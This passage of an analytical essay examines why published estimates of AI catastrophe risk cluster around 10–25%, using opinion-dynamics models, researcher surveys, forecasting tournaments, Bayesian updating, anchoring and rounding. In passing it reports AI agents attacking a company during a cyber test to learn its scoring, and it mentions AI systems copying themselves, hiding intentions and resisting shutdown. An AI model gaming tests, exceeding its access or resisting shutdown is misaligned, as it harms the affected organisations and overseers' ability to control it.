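Here xᵢ is the person's current view and ε is the distance. For example, five people might have estimates of 0%, 16%, 25%, 35% and 99%, with ε set to 15 percentage points.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 16 | 25 | 35 | 99 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 20.5 | 25.3 | 30 | 99 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 99 |

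A is 16 points from B, just too far for either to listen to the other. B averages 16 with 25, C averages all three middle views, and D averages 25 with 35. After the first round B, C and D are all within 15 points of one another, so in the second they meet at about 25.3%. A and E never move. (Strictly, all three people in the middle have ended up just above the 10–25% band, although two of them began inside it.)

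Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), used random meetings between two people instead of group averaging. If the two people's opinions are close enough, each moves partway towards the other, and otherwise neither changes. Everyone reaches one average if the maximum gap for influence is large, while several clusters remain if it is small.

This pattern looks much like public opinion on p(doom), with a group in the middle and a few people at the ends whom nobody persuades. It also fits the fact that structured debate failed to bring sceptics and worriers together, since each side would have started outside the other's range.

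### Where the model breaks down

The five-person example depends on nobody starting between 0% and 16%. If a sixth person starts at 10%, A has someone to listen to and moves from 0% to 5%, then to 11.6%, and in the third round everyone except E meets at 17.2%. In Hegselmann and Krause's larger simulations, people with extreme views also had neighbours on only one side and drifted towards the centre. With 625 opinions spread randomly over the whole scale, a distance of 15 points produced two camps, neither at the ends, and 25 points produced full agreement.

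If people averaged their estimates with nearby ones on a percentage scale, LeCun should have moved up, because many people give estimates of 5% or 10%. Leahy and Tegmark at 90%, Yudkowsky at 95% and Yampolskiy at 99.9% are also within ten points of one another. Averaging once would put all four at 93.7%, and Yampolskiy's implied chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise about 60-fold, from 0.1% to 6.3%. He later raised his estimate of catastrophe to 99.99% instead.

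Measuring estimates in log-odds solves these two problems. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) points out that these models assume people can always compromise in the middle. But the middle between 0.01% and 10% is 5% in percentages and 0.3% in log-odds. If people are influenced only by others within 2 units of log-odds, those at 10%, 16%, 25% and 35% meet at about 20%, while someone at 0.01% and someone at 99% stay where they are. Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, and Yudkowsky, at 95%, are too far apart to influence each other.

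With the same distance of 2 units, however, the model predicts that Bengio (20%), Irving (50%), Kokotajlo (70%) and Leahy (90%) would all meet at about 60% within three rounds, because each is close enough to influence the next. Nothing like this has happened. A smaller distance would prevent it, but choosing the distance to give the right answer isn't much of a test of the model. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) warns that the choice of model and settings is largely arbitrary and can change the results qualitatively. Even increasing the distance doesn't steadily produce more agreement, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field.

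The model also can't produce Hendrycks's move from about 20% to above 80%. When everyone averages the opinions within the same distance of their own, the order of opinions never changes, so he couldn't have moved past everyone in between.

Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues thought the model's sudden cut-off was hard to justify psychologically, so in *How can extremism prevail?* (2002) they gave each person an uncertainty as well as an opinion. In this version, confident people have more influence. Suppose one person says 10–90% (50 ± 40) and another says 80–90% (85 ± 5). The second range lies entirely inside the first, so the first person can move as much as halfway towards the second, to 67.5%. The second person doesn't move, because the first person's range is too wide to persuade them.

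This version predicts that very uncertain moderates will move to the extremes. In simulations where one person in eight was a confident extremist, with equal numbers at each end, most moderates about as uncertain as Leike's 10–90% range moved to the extremes, some to each end. Less uncertain moderates stayed in the centre. Hinton and many others call their figures guesses, so p(doom) seems like a topic where estimates should move to the extremes. But the Summit's most common answers were in the 20s. Perhaps people who admit to guessing are harder to persuade than their wide ranges imply, or perhaps something other than this kind of influence keeps their estimates where they are.

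### The same picture without any influence

Journalists could create the same impression just by choosing whom to quote. A good article on p(doom) needs a famous moderate, and a few extreme views make it livelier. TechRadar's 2024 article placed LeCun at "the cheeriest end" and Yampolskiy at the most pessimistic, with Hinton, Bengio and Musk in between. It said no one else came close to LeCun's optimism, although Booch had put the risk at about zero only months earlier.

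When he introduced Yampolskiy, Fridman said that the engineers he talks to mostly put the risk at 1–20%, but that it is also important to talk to people who say 70%, 80%, 90% or, like Yampolskiy, "99.99 and many more nines". This is a sensible way to choose podcast guests, but listeners who hear one person from each camp can't tell how many people are in each camp or how many hold views in between.

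The Summit's answers had no gaps around a central cluster, which suggests that selection is a major cause of the gaps in the other estimates. Invitations also shaped the Summit's sample, but nobody had to give a striking number to be included.

To separate influence from selection, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates every year, including people journalists haven't quoted. If bounded confidence explains the cluster, people just outside it should move towards it while those far away stay put. If selection explains it, individuals should show no such pattern, and the gaps should shrink once unquoted people are included.

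An experiment could also test the cut-off directly. Researchers would ask people for an estimate, show each of them a randomly chosen estimate from a named expert, and then ask again. Under bounded confidence, the expert's figure should have an effect up to some distance and very little beyond it. Comparing someone at 1% who sees 10% with someone at 50% who sees 59% would help show whether to measure that distance in percentage points or log-odds. Both gaps are nine points, but the first is more than six times as large in log-odds.

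## Surveys, tournaments and the effect of shared evidence

Anonymous surveys reach people whom journalists have never quoted. They count every answer equally, and respondents don't have to consider how shareholders or an audience will react. If famous people's figures cluster at 10–25% because of their reputations or whom the press quotes, private answers should look different, and they do. The median AI researcher said 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% at the end of 2024, and the spread of answers didn't shrink.

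Coxon claims that AI researchers express more fear in private, which suggests that anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's report of his 2021 survey, considered a similar idea and thought the data didn't fit it. Three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower averages than Bensinger's. The averages seem to depend more on who is surveyed than on whether they answer anonymously.

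### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also appeared in its 2022 survey, so the series comes close to the ideal test of convergence. In the main question on risk, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

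In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the 2022 answers with those from 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part and each saw only some of the questions. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The December 2024 median and mean below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

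| Main question | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Width of interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points | Probably 24 points |

Two other wordings gave similar results. When AI Impacts added "within the next 100 years" in 2023, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the interquartile range was 29 points wide in both 2022 and 2023.

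If shared evidence had been pulling researchers' risk estimates together, the spread should have narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Those fourteen months included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters about AI risk. Researchers clearly noticed, because their combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But their median risk estimate and the interquartile range didn't change. One possible reason is that the main risk question has no deadline, so someone can expect powerful AI much sooner without thinking it any more dangerous.

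Researchers became slightly less worried on a separate question. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, then to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. These declines came in the same year that Hinton and Bengio began warning the public.

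The standard deviation of answers to the main question, which measures disagreement, rose slightly from 22.1 points in 2022 to 23 in 2023. A chart of the mean could still make opinion look as if it had converged, because the error bars would be much shorter in 2023. Those bars show how precisely the survey estimates the mean, and they shrink as the sample grows. Nearly nine times as many people answered the question in 2023, so the standard error fell from about 1.8 points to 0.6. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their chart of AI timelines, where a narrower interval in 2023 reflects the larger sample.

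### The rise to 10%

The December 2024 median is the best survey evidence that opinion moved towards the 10–25% band, and it is exactly at the band's lower edge. However, the median's doubling from 5% to 10% makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, compared with 51% across all wordings in December 2024. If few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%, the median can jump from one to the other when no more than about one respondent in ten answers differently. The mean rose by only two points.

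In Portfolio's figures, 1,489 researchers answered some version of the question. The largest group, 49%, gave less than 10%, while 26% gave 25% or more. The remaining 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%. The 10–25% band also includes anyone who said exactly 25%, but their number is unknown.

The spread probably grew a little. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything", and gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey that appears to be this one, though the figures may combine several question wordings. The 2023 median of 5% and interquartile range of 19 points would fit quartiles of about 1% and 20%. If those were the quartiles, the interquartile range widened from 3.2 to 3.5 units in log-odds, about three times the width of the 10–25% band.

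The mean has been inside the 10–25% band since 2022 because a minority of researchers give very high answers. A journalist could truthfully report that AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average, and readers would reasonably but wrongly assume that most researchers' estimates are close to that.

### Who answers the surveys

Private answers avoid the bias towards famous people, but they have their own selection effects. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, and people who find the subject important may be more likely to reply. On the other hand, Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples. The surveys therefore can't show whether Coxon was right about his former colleagues.

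Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames the question. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a person can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about something that is almost certain to happen.

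The surveys are still much less selective than most of the estimates that reach the public. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at leading AI companies. They included Irving, who said 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledged all of this.

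Researchers may have become more worried since December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples may differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither result is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

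Earlier surveys suggest that the median can also fall. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in 2016, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a 2019 survey. In a rare comparison of the same people at two dates, the 49 who answered both surveys appeared to expect human-level AI somewhat later in the second, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This comparison was about timing, not risk, and it ended well before ChatGPT's release.

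### The 2022 tournament

AI Impacts' respondents answer alone and quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, instead gave people months to argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The other 80 were experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had incentives to share their best arguments. By the end, the medians were:

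| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Only one of the four figures is in the 10–25% band, and it is for a disaster that most people would survive. After months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Individual answers were even further apart than the medians. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction risk from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, a range roughly 12 times the width of the band in log-odds.

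The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

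An expert with these views who gave each scenario a 50% chance would put the overall risk at 6% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%). They would reach 10%, the bottom of the band, only if they were certain that progress would be rapid. The panel's medians don't combine exactly like this, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The question also leaves out disempowerment without mass death. But the answers give little reason to think that the typical expert on the panel puts the risk at 10–25%.

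Superforecasters no longer seem less worried than experts about every kind of AI disaster. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

### A debate between the worried and the unworried

After the tournament, the Institute tried a smaller experiment designed specifically to find out why people disagreed. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read one another's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might change their minds. These were the median estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

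| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the worried group's median and the sceptics' narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. In log-odds, the gap fell by only 8%, from 5.8 to 5.3. The worried group's median was within the 10–25% band both before and after the debate, so an account that left out the sceptics would give the impression that careful debate confirms that range.

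The participants found few questions that could settle their disagreement soon. One of the most promising was whether independent testers would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point.

The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly by default and wanted strong evidence to believe otherwise, while the worried group thought the arrival of a more intelligent competitor was reason enough for concern.

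### What shared evidence does to estimates

Shared evidence is the most flattering explanation for the 10–25% cluster, because it would mean that people had learned something. But it can't easily produce a cluster. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe isn't coming. Suppose testers find that a new model hides its intentions, and everyone agrees that this is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Everyone should then multiply their odds by 3:

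| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.061 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, so all three people move up by 1.1 units and remain as far apart as before. More evidence of this kind would also move them by equal amounts. Shared evidence can therefore explain why many people's estimates rose at the same time, but not why they would all stop at about the same value.

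A likelihood ratio of 3 is exactly enough to move someone from the bottom of the 10–25% band to the top, because it raises odds of 1 to 9 (10%) to 1 to 3 (25%). It also moves everyone who started in the band above 10% out of it, and moves people who started between 3.6% and 10% into it. Surveys before and after might find the same share of people at 10–25%, even though almost none of them were the same people.

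AI Impacts' results allow a rough test of whether researchers revised their estimates together between 2023 and December 2024. A rise in the median from 5% to 10% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If every researcher had updated by that ratio, quartiles of 1% and 20% would have become about 2% and 35%. Hanania's figures are 1% and 25%, so the lower quartile stayed the same and the upper one rose less than expected. Rounded answers and differences in wording could explain some of this, but nothing in the results suggests that researchers as a group saw the same alarming evidence and gave it the same weight.

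The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how large a common shift could be. The median expert's odds of catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. A more worried person who put the risk at 20% in the slow scenario and responded just as strongly would put it at 58% in the rapid one.

Under Bayes' rule, your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you might later hold, weighted by how likely you think each is, so it also makes no sense to say 2% now while predicting that the evidence will probably move you into the band. If you are sure the evidence will bring you to 15%, you should already say 15%.

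### People who read the same evidence differently

The calculation changes if people disagree about what the evidence means. For the same evidence to bring all three people in the table to 15%, the person at 2% would have to multiply their odds by about 9, the person at 20% would have to reduce theirs by about 30%, and the person at 90% would have to divide theirs by about 50.

Different readings of the same event can just as easily move people's estimates apart. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber test, mostly to find out how the test was scored. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may blame bad software design and poor isolation of the test, and apply a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Someone who expects AI systems to develop their own drives may apply a ratio of 5. If both started at 10%, the first would move to 11% and the second to 36%.

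Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found evidence of these two outlooks in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected a drive for self-preservation to emerge. The survey used five-point scales of agreement, not probabilities, so its results don't show whether respondents' estimates fell within 10–25%.

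Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of his respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

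Many AI researchers would reverse Field's explanation. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side can therefore put the other's view down to ignorance and see no need to change its own.

Field also tested whether arguments change minds by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about preventing misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results provide no evidence that one good article would bring experts closer to agreement.

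### An audience at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect on its audience. Nate Soares presented a 13-minute case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The survey adapted AI Impacts' main question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

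Over the evening, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it, so the changes were mostly away from 10–25%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
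| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates before the event, but hearing the same talk made them diverge. Afterwards, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates.

Bayes' rule allows newcomers to change their estimates much more than experts after hearing the same argument, because evidence should count only once. Someone who has already adjusted for an argument should give it a likelihood ratio of about 1 the second time. Normally this would help newcomers catch up with experts, but here they started level with the experts and overtook them. Perhaps they hadn't yet heard the best replies, or perhaps they were responding to the speaker as much as to the argument.

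Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is one reason for caution about the results. People who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are also not typical, and this audience's starting median was about ten times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report more concern after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the slight fall in the group's estimate may mean nothing.

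### Evidence that could bring estimates together

People's estimates can converge if the evidence supports a middle view over both extremes. For example, everyone might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if controlling advanced AI is easy, 15% if it is difficult and 95% if it is impossible, and disagree only about which of the three is true.

| | Easy | Difficult | Impossible | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
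| Optimist, before | 90% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Pessimist, before | 1% | 9% | 90% | 87% |
| Optimist, after | 9% | 91% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Pessimist, after | 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 22% |

Between the two dates, both people saw evidence that was 100 times as likely if control is difficult as in either of the other cases. They interpreted it the same way, but it made the optimist more worried and the pessimist less worried, and both ended up in the 10–25% range.

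This is probably the best case for saying that shared evidence could produce agreement on 10–25%. It requires evidence that strongly favours the middle case and agreement that the middle case implies about 15%, and nobody has shown either. AI systems that misbehave but that engineers manage to correct may not be such evidence, because Yampolskiy expects to see exactly that until the systems become too capable. If people thought the middle case implied 2% or 50%, the same evidence would lead them to agree on that figure instead.

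Repeated outcomes can also make people's starting views nearly irrelevant. Suppose two engineers disagree about how often a new pump will fail. One reasons as if she had seen 1 failure in 10 trials, and the other as if he had seen 9. After 1,000 real trials with 150 failures, her estimate is 15.0% (151/1,010) and his is 15.7% (159/1,010).

Estimates of extinction risk can't be tested against repeated events, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to revise them. Smaller AI disasters could happen many times. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that the first AI-driven event to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage would come by 2031, assuming one happens by 2050. Repeated disasters would bring estimates of their frequency closer together, but people could still disagree about what they imply for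 extinction. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They could find a disaster partly reassuring, while others might see it as a sign of worse to come.

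## Anchoring, question wording and round numbers

People who have seen no evidence in common can report similar figures if they have heard the same number, answered in the same units or rounded the same way. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that such influences can shift numerical estimates substantially, but it is much harder to show that they shifted any prominent person's estimate of p(doom).

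### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people given 10 and 45% among those given 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

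The starting numbers came from spinning a wheel and had nothing to do with the United Nations. They were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so a little over a third of the difference carried over. In log-odds, the answers differed by 0.9 units, which is most of the width of the 10–25% band (1.1 units).

Anchoring has held up well in later research. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues reported repeating several well-known experiments on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Their anchoring questions, on topics such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, produced larger effects than the original study had found. Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents valued a house after seeing one of several listing prices. According to Kahneman, 41% of the difference in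 listing price carried over into the agents' valuations, compared with 48% for business students, although the agents insisted that they had ignored the listing price.

The anchoring effect is less reliable when people merely come across a number. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues found little sign of such effects in 2020. Reading "10%" in a newspaper may therefore have little effect on someone's estimate. Being asked by an interviewer "Do you think it's more than 10%?" is much closer to the original experiment.

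People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, while the right answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and then adjusted too little. Adjusting too little also distorts estimates of compound events. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one from a bag that is half red. They start from the 90% and don't come down far enough. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, because they start from the low chance of each one and don't go up far enough.

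This bias could make p(doom) too high or too low. Carlsmith's scenario requires all six steps to happen, so someone who judged its probability by feel, without multiplying, would probably overestimate it. Yampolskiy thinks one fatal bug in a century would be enough to cause catastrophe, and people who judge that risk by feel would probably underestimate it. Sceptics and pessimists can each accuse the other of this bias, depending on which picture of catastrophe they think is right.

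### Percentages or odds

The best direct evidence on extinction estimates comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. When people answered in percentages, the median estimated chance of human extinction was 5%. When they answered in odds of "1 in" some number, with examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. In log-odds, the difference is 13.6 units, roughly twelve times the width of the 10–25% band.

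A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* called this strong evidence of anchoring in both directions, since a percentage scale also draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the Institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities.

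The commenter agreed, but said a much smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, a median of 2% would become 1 in 50,000, which nobody would cite as evidence that experts are worried.

The survey introduced the odds format and the rare examples together, so either could have caused the drop. Another commenter suspected the examples and suggested testing this with two groups. One would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter most, only the first group should give tiny estimates.

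The first commenter expected the units to matter even with few examples, because 0.1% sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high. On this view, some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and choose whichever number conveys that on the scale they are given. They would then give different numbers in the two versions of the survey while holding the same opinion.

The lower answer is not good evidence of the public's real opinion. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet ends humanity's prospects in the next century at about 1 in a million. Someone who sincerely gave 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes would have to think that AI, nuclear war and pandemics combined are less dangerous than Ord thinks asteroids and comets are. Many respondents probably had no settled probability in mind for either format to uncover.

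Reporters and podcasters almost always ask for p(doom) as a percentage. If experts respond to this format even a little like the public does, it could raise the lowest estimates without affecting people who already say 20% or 50%. Nobody seems to have tested this on the people whose estimates make the news.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts' surveys show that wording also affects researchers' answers. In 2023, their median estimate was 5% on the main question but 10% on the one that named loss of human control as the cause. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The group's medians are therefore inconsistent, although no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent, because different researchers answered the two questions.

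Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in an experiment published in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. A specific cause makes a story easier to imagine, even though it also makes the story less likely.

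The median answer to the narrower wording reaches the lower edge of the 10–25% band, but the median answer to the broader wording doesn't, so a writer can support or deny the claim that the typical AI researcher was in the band in 2023 by choosing which one to cite. The 100-year deadline made no difference to the broader wording's median, which suggests that many respondents were expressing a general level of worry and paid little attention to the time limit.

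### Rounding

We would also expect medians of 5% and 10% if people round their answers. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) studied how older Americans answered survey questions about the chance of various events in their lives. Most people gave multiples of 5 and used finer values mainly near 0% and 100%. Manski and Molinari proposed using all of a person's answers to estimate how coarsely that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range.

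Musk's and Hinton's figures for AI are all multiples of 10, including the 80% or 90% Musk gave for a good outcome. By this method, Musk's "10%" would mean anything from 5% to 15%, and half of that range is below the 10–25% band.

Suppose three people privately estimate 8%, 11% and 13%. If they round to the nearest 10, they will all say 10%. Their apparent spread will be zero, although the third person's odds are 1.7 times the first's, and the first will seem to be inside the band when he isn't. More generally, coarser rounding lets a wider range of opinions count as 10–25%:

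| Rounding to the nearest | Possible answers in the band | Underlying estimates | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every whole number from 10% to 25% | 9.5–25.5% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% | 7.5–27.5% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10%, 20% | 5–25% | 1.8 |

Rounding can explain why estimates from a single date cluster, but it can explain convergence only if people started to round more coarsely after 2023, and there is no reason to think they did.

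Some round numbers aren't estimates. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. When the US Health and Retirement Study later asked some people who had answered 50% whether they thought the event was equally likely to happen or not, or were just unsure, many said they were unsure.

Hinton used 50% to mean "I don't know" when he told METR that "we haven't got a clue". In conversations about AI, 10% may similarly have come to mean something like "I don't know, but it's too likely to ignore". If so, people who say 10% agree that the risk is worth worrying about, but they may not agree on its size. An interviewer could check by asking whether 5% or 20% would have been just as good an answer.

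### Ord's one in ten

If any published estimate anchored the later debate, it was probably Ord's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at 1 in 10, and the total from all causes at 1 in 6, which he compared to Russian roulette. Both numbers lie in the 10–25% band, and 1 in 6 is close to its midpoint in log-odds.

Estimates by the people who knew Ord's 10% best did not cluster around it. It came out three years before p(doom) became popular, and most people working on AI safety must have come across it. Yet Carlsmith's estimate a year later was half as high, and the medians in Bensinger's survey that same year were two and three times as high. Even estimates that matched Ord's number did not always cover the same period. Hubinger also gave 10%, but over a decade instead of a century, which averages about 1% a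 year, compared with about 0.1% for Ord.

An anchor at 10% would be hard to detect because people choose 10% so often without one. An anchor from Russian roulette, with its one-in-six chance of death, should be easier to detect, since few people would say 17% without that comparison in mind. Bengio has also used the comparison, but none of the prominent people discussed so far gives 17% as their p(doom).

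*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were reluctant to change their forecasts. This is further evidence against a strong influence from other people's numbers. However, the participants' own first forecasts may have been stronger anchors than anything they heard later.

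### Hinton on Newsnight

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton on BBC Newsnight. According to NDTV Profit, she gave him Hubinger's figure and asked if he too thought AI was more than 10% likely to wipe us out in the next ten years. Hinton said the question was hard because we have never created beings that may soon be smarter than us, then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also reports him saying that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

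The exchange resembles the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which people compared the answer with a number from a wheel before estimating it. But Derbyshire's number came from a researcher who works on the problem, so Hinton could reasonably give it some weight. It was also the bottom of his usual 10–20% range.

Hinton might have agreed to a different number just as readily. In July 2025 he accepted Thompson's suggestion of about 20% within 20 years. The two answers are consistent, since a steady risk of 10% per decade comes to 19% over two decades. Perhaps he has a stable view of roughly 1% a year, although his estimate of 10–20% over thirty years doesn't fit it. He is at least as likely to have agreed to two numbers that both sounded about right.

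Someone who agrees with a suggested number has not necessarily been anchored by it. An anchor changes what people think, but someone who answers "not unreasonable" may just see no point in arguing over a guess. Leike also accepted a range his interviewer had proposed, and Musk may have done so with The Economist. We can't show that the suggested figures changed their estimates without knowing what each of them would have said unprompted.

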